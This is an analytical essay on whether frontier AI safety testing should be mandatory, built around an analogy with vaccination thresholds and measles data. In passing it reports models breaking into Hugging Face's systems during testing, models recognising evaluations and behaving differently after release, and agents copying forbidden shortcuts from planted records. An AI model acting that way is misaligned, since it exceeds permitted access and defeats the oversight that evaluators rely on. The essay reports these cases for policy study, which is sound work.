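# Mandatory or Voluntary Safety Testing of Frontier AI: What the Vaccination Threshold Argument Shows

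## Shared testing before release, and the argument from vaccination

Safety testing of frontier AI checks the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually in the days or weeks before a company releases them. It depends largely on companies' willingness to give outsiders access, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should require it. One possible argument for requiring it comes from public health. States sometimes make vaccination compulsory because free choice can leave too few people vaccinated to stop an infection from circulating. If testing AI models protects the public in a similar way, the same reasoning might justify requiring companies to allow it.

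A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Its developer is the company or laboratory that trains it and decides whether to release it. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, proposed a legal definition that covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated reading of a policy proposal by OpenAI, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

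### How a test before release works

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer gives testers access to a model before the public can use it. The testers may be the developer's own staff, a contracted firm, academics or a government body. The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with several developers, and the UK AI Security Institute. Their level of access varies. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would. Gray-box access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it, adds some view of the internals, such as the model's written reasoning, but not the full set of parameters. White-box access includes all the parameters.

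Testers look for a short list of severe dangers. Anthropic names biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these worse. The proposal that Khan annotated, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), has a similar list but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. To measure a danger, testers set the model a task that stands in for it, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) suggested testing in two stages. The first would be a fast, broad automated pass that tolerates false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. In the second, human experts would examine whatever was flagged more slowly.

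Testers seldom have much time for the slow part of testing. A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for 30 days of voluntary testing before general release, reportedly reduced from 90 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers sometimes get days where they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large experiments in the time available. Good test material is also expensive. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

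A test makes people safer only if the developer acts on the result, by training the dangerous ability out of the model, adding filters, restricting the model to vetted customers, or withholding it. So the effectiveness of a test, like that of a vaccine, has to include what follows. It is the fraction by which the test and its consequences reduce onward transmission where something spreads, or harm where nothing does.

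Shared testing is pre-deployment evaluation by an outside body or a rival developer, with common methods and results shared with others. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to it in 2025, when each tested the other's models. Much outside testing does not meet this definition. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) distinguishes second-party evaluators, who work under contract to the developer, from independent third parties. Even independent evaluators depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side."

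Test results also have to reach other developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that developers disclose safety-critical findings to government and to each other so they could respond. American practice has since moved the other way, at least in public. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. If CAISI finds a flaw in a confidential evaluation, the model has still had an outside test, but a rival whose model has the same flaw may never learn of it.

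### Voluntary agreement, mandate and gate

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can decline testing or stop cooperating without breaking the law. A mandate is a legal duty to submit to testing. A gate is a rule that bars a developer from releasing a model until it has passed a test or an authority has approved it.

Vaccination law contains both kinds of compulsion, mandates and gates. England and Wales mandated smallpox vaccination from 1853 and fined people who did not comply. All fifty US states use a gate, making vaccination a condition of attending public school, though most allow exemptions for religious or philosophical beliefs.

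A law can require safety testing without giving the tester power to block a release, a distinction that is easy to miss in AI policy. OpenAI proposes that the law require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend mitigations but could not block release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan observes that such a requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows, since an understaffed agency would run out of time.

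Anthropic's framework would add enforcement. It gives legislators options for letting an agency fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The grounds would include a finding, by the developer or an independent evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. To prevent overreach, the law could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, or make it go to court first. Developers would not need approval before release, so this is closer to a power to block than to a strict gate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, "release gate regulation", in which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model.

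If the vaccination argument works, it supports making safety testing mandatory. It doesn't obviously support making release depend on the results, because that also requires the tests to be good enough for deciding which models the public may have.

### The argument in four premises

A vaccinated person is less likely to catch an infection and so less likely to pass it on, which also protects unvaccinated neighbours. When coverage, the share of the population that has been vaccinated, rises above the herd-immunity threshold, each case leads on average to less than one new case and the infection can no longer sustain itself. (In the simplest model, with a perfect vaccine, the threshold is 1 − 1/R0, where R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.) But a person whose neighbours are mostly vaccinated has little to gain from a dose.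 Some will free ride, relying on other people's vaccinations, and coverage may settle below the threshold even though nearly everyone would be better off above it. Making vaccination compulsory can raise coverage above the threshold.

Carried over to AI, the argument runs:

1. Testing one developer's model lowers the risk to people who do not use that model.
2. This protection depends on coverage and has a threshold: once testing covers a large enough share, the untested remainder no longer poses a serious danger.
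3. When developers choose freely, coverage stays below the threshold.
4. A mandate would lift coverage above the threshold at an acceptable cost.

Therefore the law should make testing mandatory.

No author appears to have mapped vaccine coverage onto pre-deployment testing in this way. The argument is reconstructed from research on the epidemiology and economics of vaccination and on AI governance. The nearest policy comparison is in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which groups AI safety with disease control and clean air as a public good, meaning that its benefits reach everybody and are not used up. A company bears the cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to rely on the efforts of others.

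That reasoning supports premise 1, and premise 3 in so far as it predicts too little testing, but it does not support premise 2. Clean air is also a public good, and it improves a little with each factory that fits a filter, but there is no number of filters at which the remaining smoke stops being a problem. An economist could still recommend compulsory filters, but for reasons unrelated to herd immunity. Blomquist and colleagues do not recommend a specific policy.

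Other writers have borrowed from epidemiology without addressing compulsion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats a type of AI incident like an infectious hazard that passes through phases, each with its own policy measures. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) covers defences for agents, meaning running copies of a model that take actions with tools, and extends the idea of immunity to collectives of agents. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* uses the most similar vocabulary, including both "coverage" and "reproduction numbers". But it uses "coverage" for the reach of the machinery that detects and corrects known kinds of misbehaviour, and its reproduction numbers apply to a tendency of AI systems to build uncooperative successors. A testing mandate instead acts on a developer's decision whether to hand over a model.

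### Filling in the correspondences

The argument needs an AI counterpart for each part of the medical story.

| Vaccination | Counterpart in AI | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A developer, a model or a running agent | The developer chooses, the model takes the test, and the agents act in the world |
| Dose | A test and the changes a developer makes because of it | A test alone is closer to screening than to vaccination |
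| Infection | A dangerous flaw in one model, or unsafe behaviour that agents pick up from each other | A flaw in one model does not infect another |
| Contact | Messages, shared files and tools that connect agents | A person can misuse a model that has no contact with any other |
| Immunity | Resistance to misuse or to unsafe behaviour | A new version of the model may lack it |

Some of the analogy's looseness is tolerable. Three different things take the place of the person, but this only means that we must state what any coverage figure counts. If four of five developers submit to testing, coverage is 80 per cent of developers, but it could be under half of all running agents if the fifth developer is the largest.

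The dose fits the analogy less well because of its timing. A vaccine should be given before exposure, but a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal testing. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) will do harm during training or internal tests.

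Passing a safety test is also not equivalent to immunity. The critical essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". Models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, as Chan told Axios, and may behave differently after release, a problem with no medical parallel. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) recommends borrowing from epidemiology but notes the same limit in its comparison of agents to bacteria, because agents can reason about what is coming.

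Infection is the hardest part of the analogy to match, and premise 2 depends on it. Epidemiology has a threshold because cases cause further cases, so interrupting enough chains of infection makes the rest die out. Suppose that the counterpart of infection is a dangerous flaw in a single model, such as a tendency to give real help with a biological weapon. Premise 1 holds, because the flaw endangers people who never use the model. But the flaw does not spread to a competitor's model, and testing the competitor's model does not contain it. If there are five equally dangerous models, each with its own users, and the test is perfect, testing four of them removes four fifths of the expected harm and leaves the fifth model as dangerous as it was. Each additional model tested removes the same amount of harm, so there is no threshold.

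Unsafe behaviour that passes between agents is a better candidate. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proposes to judge a population of agents by whether a dangerous behaviour, once it appears, dies out or reaches most of the system. Epidemiologists ask almost the same question about a disease. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe how such behaviour could spread. One agent finds a forbidden shortcut, and others come across it in a message or a shared file, adopt it and pass it on. Control is lost if the shortcut spreads faster than it is corrected. In their experiment, agents took prohibited actions in at most 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of cases after the researchers had planted a record of unsafe work in progress. This is evidence that agents are susceptible, but Wu and colleagues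 state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

Many agents can also fail together without any transmission between them. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so the same situation may cause many of them to fail at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes this correlated failure from failure that spreads between agents, and cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) that found the risks from spread between agents easy to mitigate at present.

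If spread between agents is the right counterpart, premise 2 might be true, but the test would have to change. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon reveals little about whether it will copy a bad idea from another agent. Of the four dangers on Anthropic's list, only loss of control is closely related to such copying. To test for it, testers would have to expose the model to the work of misbehaving agents, as Wu and colleagues did.

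## The herd-immunity threshold and the conditions it rests on

The formula for the herd-immunity threshold holds only under certain conditions, and whether anything similar can hold for AI depends mostly on those conditions.

### From one case to a threshold

R0 is the average number of people one infectious person infects in a population where nobody is immune. Ashby and Best (2021), in *Herd immunity*, treat it as the product of three quantities: the number of susceptible people an infectious person meets per day, the chance of transmission at each meeting, and the number of days the person stays infectious. R0 therefore depends on the population as well as the virus, and the same virus can have a higher R0 in a crowded town than among scattered farms.

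Now suppose that a fraction v of the population is immune and that people meet at random. Of the R0 people whom a case would otherwise have infected, a fraction v cannot catch the infection, so the case infects only R0(1 − v) others. Spread dies out when this number is below 1:

R0(1 − v) < 1, which rearranges to v > 1 − 1/R0.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the herd-immunity threshold. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011), a review for doctors and public health staff, illustrates it with an infection whose R0 is 4. With no immunity, one case leads to 4 cases and then to 16. When three quarters of the population are immune, three of the four people a case would have infected are protected. Each case then produces one more, so the number of cases holds steady, and any further immunity makes it fall.

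Infections still occur after a population crosses the threshold. If 80 per cent are immune and R0 is 4, each case causes 0.8 new ones on average. A traveller who brings the infection in starts a chain that averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 cases. At 90 per cent immunity, the average is under two. Unvaccinated people can still catch the disease from such a chain, but the chain soon ends.

### When the vaccine is imperfect

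Real vaccines fail in some people. Fine and colleagues write E for a vaccine's effectiveness, which they define as the reduction in transmission to and from vaccinated people, compared with unvaccinated people in the same population. If coverage is v, each case now infects R0(1 − vE) others. Setting this equal to 1 gives the critical coverage, Vc:

Vc = (1 − 1/R0)/E.

For an R0 of 4 and a vaccine with E = 0.9, the critical coverage is 83 per cent. At E = 0.75 it is 100 per cent. At E = 0.7, each case still causes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 new ones even if everyone is vaccinated, so the infection keeps spreading. Whenever E is smaller than 1 − 1/R0, no level of coverage is enough. India's campaign against polio had a similar problem because the standard oral vaccine gave low protection there. Fine and colleagues report that the campaign responded with as many as 20 doses per child and with vaccines aimed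 at a single type of the virus. Compulsion would not have solved this, since a law can raise v but not E. Similarly, a law that made AI developers submit to weak tests could increase the number of developers tested but would not make the tests better.

Measles leaves very little room for a weak vaccine. Ashby and Best give its R0 as 12 to 18, though Marye, Toth and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Burden of a Measles Outbreak Revealed by Genomic and Transmission Models*, estimated only 9 for a recent outbreak on the border of Utah and Arizona. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine give about 97 per cent protection, according to *Epidemiological review on the resurgence of measles outbreaks in Canada*. One dose gives about 93 per cent, a figure that Hoodline's *CDC report reveals brutal toll of measles siege in west Texas* (2026) relays from the US Centers for Disease Control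 and Prevention. Both numbers measure protection against catching measles, so they only approximate E. Putting them into the formula gives these critical coverages:

| R0 | Perfect vaccine | Two doses (E = 0.97) | One dose (E = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.0% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| 9 | 88.9% | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| 12 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 98.6% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 96.2% | No coverage is enough |
| 18 | 94.4% | 97.4% | No coverage is enough |

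A difference of four percentage points in effectiveness hardly matters at an R0 of 4, but at 15 or above it determines whether herd immunity is possible. American health officials usually aim for 95 per cent coverage. With two doses, that is enough if R0 is 12, but if R0 is 18, each case still causes about 1.4 others. Marye and colleagues put the required coverage at 97 per cent or more.

The history of measles in Britain fits the formula fairly well. Ashby and Best report that the UK recorded between 200,000 and 800,000 cases a year before the vaccine. They put R0 in the UK at 15 and the threshold at 93 per cent. Uptake reached that level in 1992, and annual cases never exceeded 500 over the next ten years. False claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism then pushed uptake down to 80 per cent by 2004. Several outbreaks followed, and the UK lost its official measles elimination status in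 2018. But annual cases had already fallen below 100,000 while uptake was still rising, so much of the benefit came before the UK reached the threshold.

### A vaccine has to reduce transmission

Herd immunity depends entirely on a vaccine's effect on transmission. Fine and colleagues stress that a vaccine that prevented illness without changing recipients' risk of infection or their infectiousness would protect only the people who received it. E in the formula would then be zero, even if the vaccine prevented every death.

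Several countries have interrupted the spread of wild poliovirus using inactivated polio vaccine alone, although some people once mistakenly believed that it prevented paralysis but not infection. Vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* bacteria prevent illness and also stop people from carrying the bacteria in the nose. In some populations, between one third and two thirds of the total fall in disease occurred among people too old to have received the vaccine. Researchers have also worked on malaria vaccines that would benefit only people other than the recipient, whose antibodies would block the parasite's development inside the mosquito.

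Tetanus has no herd-immunity threshold because people do not pass it on. They catch it when bacterial spores, usually from soil, enter a wound. R0 is therefore zero, and vaccination protects only the person vaccinated. If nine in ten people have had the vaccine, the tenth faces the same danger from a dirty wound as if nobody had. Each vaccination prevents the same expected amount of harm, whether it is the first or the last.

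Both cases have AI counterparts. A dangerous flaw confined to one developer's model is like tetanus, except that it can harm people who never used the model. If a test led a developer to stop its agents from acting on a dangerous idea but not from passing it to other agents, the test would be like a vaccine that prevents illness but not transmission. Other developers' agents would be as exposed as before.

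### Groups that differ, and groups that keep apart

The derivation also assumes that people meet at random and that vaccination reaches them at random. Neither assumption is true of any real population. To show what can change, Fine and colleagues give an example of two groups, one at high risk and one at low risk. Each high-risk case infects five other high-risk people, and each low-risk case infects one other low-risk person. Infections in the high-risk group multiply by five in each generation, so R0 is 5 and the threshold under random vaccination is 80 per cent.

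However, only the high-risk group makes the number of cases grow. Vaccinating 80 per cent of that group reduces its reproduction number to 5 × 0.2 = 1, which stops growth without vaccinating anyone else. If the high-risk group is a tenth of the population, growth can be stopped by vaccinating 8 per cent of the population, all of them in that group, instead of 80 per cent at random.

Conversely, in the same example, health workers could reach 80 per cent of the whole population by vaccinating 89 per cent of the low-risk group and none of the high-risk group, but the infection would still multiply by five among the people who spread it most. Calculating the threshold from average behaviour does not help either. With a tenth of the population at high risk, the average person would infect 1.4 others, and the formula would put the threshold at 29 per cent. Fine and colleagues explain that R0 has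 to describe a typical infectious person, because the best-connected groups dominate transmission in a mixed population.

Clusters of unvaccinated people can cause outbreaks even where everyone behaves alike. Suppose an infection has an R0 of 15 and the vaccine has E = 0.97. Suppose also that 4 per cent of the population belong to a community whose members mix almost entirely with each other, and that 30 per cent of them are vaccinated, against 98 per cent of everybody else. Overall coverage is then just over 95 per cent. Each case causes about 0.7 others outside the community, so chains of infection die out there, but more than ten inside it. Ashby and Best write that herd immunity "operates at a local level". According to Fine and colleagues, such clusters can form because parents who decline vaccination tend to know each other, and because some religious communities avoid vaccines and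 keep largely to themselves.

### Measles in Texas, Utah and Pennsylvania

In January 2025 an unvaccinated child in rural Gaines County, west Texas, fell ill with measles. By the time the outbreak ended in August, 762 people had confirmed infections and two had died. Crisp, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, found that 97 per cent of the first 207 patients were unvaccinated or had no known vaccination record. More than two thirds lived in Gaines County, most of them in one close-knit community.

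MMR coverage among Texas kindergarteners was 93.2 per cent, and in the counties with outbreaks it ranged from 77.3 to 94.6 per cent. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Disparities Highlighted in MMR Vaccine Uptake by School in Texas, Research Shows* (2025) gives 82 per cent for Gaines County but as little as 46 per cent in some of its schools. If R0 is 15 and children receive the two-dose vaccine, each case would cause 1.4 others at the state's coverage, 3.1 at the county's and 8.3 at that of the schools with the lowest coverage. These estimates are rough because they treat kindergarten coverage as if it were immunity in the whole population. The state average was probably already a little too low and the local figures were far lower, so the Texas outbreak is not a pure case of an under-vaccinated cluster within a state whose average was safe.

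Simulations based on the Utah–Arizona outbreak, which began in August 2025, show how little indirect protection a community gets when coverage is far below the threshold. Marye and colleagues estimated that about half of the affected community's 5,913 residents were vaccinated, then simulated the arrival of one infectious person 1,000 times. Without isolation or quarantine, 22 per cent of the simulated outbreaks ended by chance before reaching ten cases. Among the rest, the median outbreak infected 2,791 people, close to the total number of unvaccinated residents.

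Pennsylvania's outbreak in 2026 is larger and less contained. The state's kindergarten coverage had fallen to 93.2 per cent, the same as in Texas. Coverage was 88 per cent in Lancaster County, which has the country's largest Amish population (Smith and Ungar, 2026, *As a historic measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country, more show openness*). A 2022 survey found that only about three in ten Amish families had vaccinated their children. By 4 November, the state had 1,467 confirmed cases and six deaths (Herriman, 2026, *Pennsylvania*). About a third of the cases, 504, were in Lancaster County, and the rest were spread over 44 other counties. Weekly cases have declined since early September, but health officials do not think the spread is under control (Political Wire, 2026, *Pennsylvania Races to Stem Measles Outbreak*).

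Clustering explains only part of so wide a spread. Amish families shop and do business with their neighbours, and coverage among those neighbours has been falling too. Smith and Ungar report that national coverage among kindergarteners fell from 95.2 per cent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. Over three quarters of states are now below the 95 per cent target, according to KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026). *Measles resurgence in England* describes a similar change in 2023 and 2024, from outbreaks concentrated in under-vaccinated communities to wider transmission as overall coverage declined. Measles can multiply in a community with very low coverage, and how far it then spreads depends on everyone else's coverage.

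School records from South Carolina, where 997 people caught measles between October 2025 and March 2026, suggest that higher vaccination coverage gradually reduces the risk of an outbreak, even below the herd-immunity threshold. CIDRAP's *Two new reports highlight obstacles to containing US measles outbreaks* summarises the analysis, which was done by researchers at Cornell University. Coverage averaged 82.5 per cent at schools with measles exposures and 91.0 per cent at schools without any. Among the exposed schools, it averaged 77 per cent at those that had to quarantine pupils more than once and 86 per cent at those that did so only once. The average for schools without exposures was still below the measles threshold for any R0 from 12 to 18.

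### Why vaccination programmes aim for everyone

Herd immunity also wears off. Children are born without immunity, protection from some vaccines wanes, and a virus can evolve until old immunity no longer works, which is why people need a new influenza vaccine every year. Fine and colleagues add that people who avoid infection only because their neighbours are immune remain fully susceptible, and may catch the disease years later, when it can be more dangerous. In Greece, partial vaccination coverage against rubella lowered transmission enough to delay infection in unvaccinated girls until they were old enough to be pregnant, and more babies were born with birth defects, the most serious consequence of the disease.

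For these reasons, Fine and colleagues advise managers of vaccination programmes to be wary of target thresholds. They say that in most circumstances managers should aim for 100 per cent coverage with all recommended doses, knowing they will fall short but hoping to pass the real threshold, whatever it is. Managers seldom know their true coverage either. Records can be late, incomplete or even falsified, and the smallpox campaign often vaccinated the same people repeatedly while missing others every time. Fine and colleagues also warn that mathematical models are "just tautologies of their assumptions".

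Ashby and Best have more confidence in the simple formula, which they call "remarkably accurate for informing vaccination programs". The two views are compatible. The formula explains why measles requires much higher coverage than an infection with an R0 of 4, and it came close to predicting what happened in Britain. But it is much less reliable for deciding when a programme can stop. Measles researchers have decades of data and still disagree about whether 95 per cent is enough. An AI regulator has no comparable record, so it would have little basis for exempting one developer from testing because enough others had taken part.

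## When free choice falls short, and when that justifies compulsion

Premise 3 of the vaccination argument is that coverage stays below the threshold when people choose freely. The best-known model of the choice to vaccinate supports this premise. But low coverage alone doesn't justify a mandate, since compelling everyone may leave people no better off than free choice, and sometimes leaves them worse off.

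### The vaccination game

*Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) treats childhood vaccination as a game, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what others choose. A parent weighs the expected harm of vaccinating against the expected harm of not vaccinating, which falls as other children get vaccinated because the child becomes less likely to catch the infection. Let r be the harm of a vaccination divided by the harm of an infection, so that r = 0.1 means a vaccination is a tenth as harmful as an infection.

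The model assumes a perfect vaccine given at birth, random mixing, and lifelong immunity after infection. Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, restate its formula for the chance that an unvaccinated person eventually catches the infection. Below the herd-immunity threshold, at coverage p, that chance is

π = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)).

Above the threshold it is zero. Vaccination is worthwhile for the individual when π is greater than r. If it is, more parents vaccinate, coverage rises and π falls. If π is less than r, parents stop vaccinating and π rises again. Coverage therefore settles where π equals r, which gives

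p = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no parent can do better by changing only their own choice. The threshold is 1 − 1/R0, so coverage under free choice falls short of it whenever r is above zero. If r reaches 1 − 1/R0, nobody vaccinates.

| R0 | r | Threshold | Coverage under free choice | People who eventually catch the infection: no vaccine | People who eventually catch the infection: free choice |
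|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 0.001 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% | under 0.01% |

Free choice never eliminates the infection in this model, but it can come very close. In the last row, coverage is less than a hundredth of a percentage point below the threshold. That row represents a disease like measles, with parents who believe the vaccine is a thousandth as harmful as the disease. Free riding by such parents can't explain the fall in British uptake to 80 per cent by 2004. With an R0 of 15, the model gives 80 per cent coverage only if parents believe the vaccine is two thirds as harmful as measles.

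Cojocaru and Bauch (2009), in *Vaccination Strategies of Population Groups with Distinct Perceived Probabilities of Infection*, cite a survey in Hackney, London, in which 34 per cent of parents thought immunisation more dangerous than childhood diseases. In a German survey, a quarter of respondents thought vaccines dangerous. There is also some evidence of free riding. Among readers of *Mothering* magazine, those who did not vaccinate were more likely to believe that vaccination was unnecessary because other parents had vaccinated their children.

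Influenza fits the free-riding explanation better, because the benefit of a flu vaccine is small enough for many healthy adults that the inconvenience matters. Roughly half of Americans skip the vaccine each year despite official advice. *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) reports that this pattern is consistent with a Nash equilibrium.

Bauch and Earn also concluded that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake more when R0 is high, as with measles. Their formula supports this for a scare bad enough to stop vaccination, because uptake starts higher when R0 is high. For a milder scare, the formula shows uptake falling more when R0 is low. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.4, coverage drops by about 6 points at an R0 of 10, from 88.9 to 83.3 per cent, but by 28 points at an R0 of 2, from 44.4 to 16.7 per cent. Bauch and Earn add that coverage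 is hard to restore after a scare, even when perceived risk has fallen a long way.

For an AI developer, r would be the cost of being tested divided by the developer's own loss if its model caused a disaster. That ratio could be high even if the developer had no mistaken beliefs, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Better information might persuade a frightened parent to vaccinate, but it would not change the developer's ratio much.

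### When people can see the danger coming

The eradication of smallpox by 1980 is a problem for the theory, because vaccination was voluntary in many places, including some Indian states. In *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, Perisic and Bauch (2009) proposed that voluntary vaccination could eradicate smallpox because the disease spreads mainly through prolonged face-to-face contact, so people can often see who is likely to infect them.

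Perisic and Bauch simulated a random network of 5,000 people, each with ten contacts on average, and infected ten people at the start. Each day, an infectious person had a 2 per cent chance of infecting each susceptible contact, and people stayed infectious for an average of 19 days. The disease killed 30 per cent of those who caught it. The vaccine worked 95 per cent of the time, and people believed it carried a 0.1 per cent risk of death, a figure the researchers set high because people tend to exaggerate vaccine risks. Every day, each unvaccinated person counted their sick contacts and got vaccinated if doing so gave the better expected outcome.

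With one sick contact, a person's chance of catching the disease that day and dying of it is 2 per cent of 30 per cent, or 0.6 per cent. That is six times the perceived risk from the vaccine, so the person gets vaccinated immediately. The contacts of each case form a ring of immune people around it, so selfish choices end the outbreak with few people infected and few vaccinated, which is nearly the best result for everyone.

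The researchers then gave people more contacts but lowered the risk from each one, keeping the overall risk of infection the same. With 100 contacts, a single sick one had only a 0.2 per cent chance a day of infecting a given person. The resulting daily risk of death, 0.06 per cent, was lower than the perceived risk from the vaccine, so the person would wait. Past a certain number of contacts, the infection got past the incomplete rings and spread until almost everyone had either caught it or been vaccinated. The researchers associate this outcome with airborne diseases such as measles. When they used the real risk of the smallpox vaccine instead of an inflated one, voluntary vaccination contained the outbreak at every number of contacts they simulated.

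Voluntary vaccination succeeds in Perisic and Bauch's simulation because people can see a nearby case and respond in time, not just because their contacts are local. Tjikundi and Broom put the vaccination game on contact networks recorded in real places, including a village in Malawi and a primary school, but assumed that people knew only the average risk in the population and not their own. Free riding persisted. In the Malawi network, vaccination stopped entirely once its relative cost, r, reached 0.59, compared with 0.64 in a population of the same size that mixed at random. On the networks where the number of contacts varied most from person to person, coverage was higher than under random mixing when r was low, but fell faster as r rose.

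In Perisic and Bauch's model, voluntary control requires symptoms to appear as soon as a person becomes infectious, and a vaccine that works at once. They expect it to fail more easily if people transmit the disease before they look ill, or if contacts change quickly. Both problems are likely with AI. A dangerous ability may show no sign until someone uses it, and AI agents can exchange files with strangers in seconds.

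### A vaccination game with real players

Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, tested the theory on 384 students in Hong Kong. In each of 20 rounds, the computer put players into new groups of eight. Each player started with 80 units of money and could buy a "shield" for 5. The instructions described the danger as "turning red" and did not mention disease. Turning red cost a player between 8 and 80 units, depending on the version of the game. The risk to players without a shield depended on how many others in the group had one, following the same formula as in Bauch and Earn's game. Players made their decisions without seeing the others' choices.

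| R0 | Loss from infection, as a multiple of the vaccine's cost | Vaccinated players needed | Average number vaccinated | Herd immunity predicted | Herd immunity achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 of 8 | 1.9 | 0% | 8.75% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 of 8 | 4.4 | 68% | 78.75% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 6 of 8 | 4.8 | 50% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 of 8 | 5.9 | 95% | 66.67% |

The predictions assume that each player decides at random whether to buy a shield, using the best probability, since identical players have no way of agreeing who should buy one. In the mildest version, a shield was never worth buying. It cost 5, while a player without one had an expected loss of 4 (a 50 per cent chance of losing 8), even if nobody else had a shield. Players still bought one about a quarter of the time. In the most dangerous version, they bought one less often than predicted.

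Lim and Zhang conclude that compulsion is unnecessary when the benefit of vaccination is large enough compared with its cost. Their experimental results support this less well than the theory does. In the most dangerous version, where the loss was sixteen times the price of protection, a third of the groups still fell short of the six vaccinations required. The average was almost exactly six, but many groups had only five. The stakes were also small, as the largest possible loss in a round was worth about one US dollar. Nobody could build a reputation, because the computer reshuffled the groups every round. Frontier developers are few, know each other and make the same choice repeatedly, so they might coordinate better than strangers.

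The experiment also tested how the shape of the risk curve affects people's choices. In the standard game, the risk to an unvaccinated player declines slowly as more players vaccinate, then steeply near the threshold, which maintains the incentive to vaccinate. Lim and Zhang ran another version in which the risk declined in equal steps to zero at the same threshold. This made it safer to remain unvaccinated at intermediate coverage, and fewer players vaccinated. The theory predicted that the chance of herd immunity would drop from 50 to 14 per cent, and it did drop significantly.

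### Why compelling everyone can be worse than free choice

In Bauch and Earn's game with an R0 of 10 and an r of 0.1, free choice leaves everybody with an expected harm of 0.1, counting the harm of one infection as 1. Vaccinated people bear that harm from the vaccine, and unvaccinated people bear it from a 10 per cent chance of infection. Vaccinating everybody by law would eliminate the disease but leave the average harm at 0.1. The best outcome is to vaccinate exactly 90 per cent, which stops the infection and spares the rest the vaccine, for an average harm of 0.09.

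Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator (1991), in *Externalities and compulsary vaccinations*, proved a stronger result: in a broad class of models where people's costs differ, universal compulsion is strictly worse than free choice. Chen and Toxvaerd (2014), in *The Economics of Vaccination*, trace this to the fact that a person who is already immune is unaffected by whether anyone else gets vaccinated. Compelling the remaining people therefore does nothing for those who chose the vaccine, and it harms those who declined, because they preferred the risk of infection to vaccination.

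For example, suppose that R0 is 10 and that an infection again counts as a harm of 1. Vaccination causes a harm of 0.05 to nine people in ten and 0.5 to the tenth, who perhaps has an allergy or a strong objection. Under free choice, coverage settles at 89.5 per cent. Almost everyone in the low-harm group vaccinates, nobody in the high-harm group does, and the average harm is 0.05. Universal compulsion raises the average to 0.095, nearly double, because a tenth of the population now suffers a large harm from vaccinations that protect nobody else. Vaccinating the whole low-harm group and nobody else would be ideal, giving 90 per cent coverage and an average harm of 0.045.

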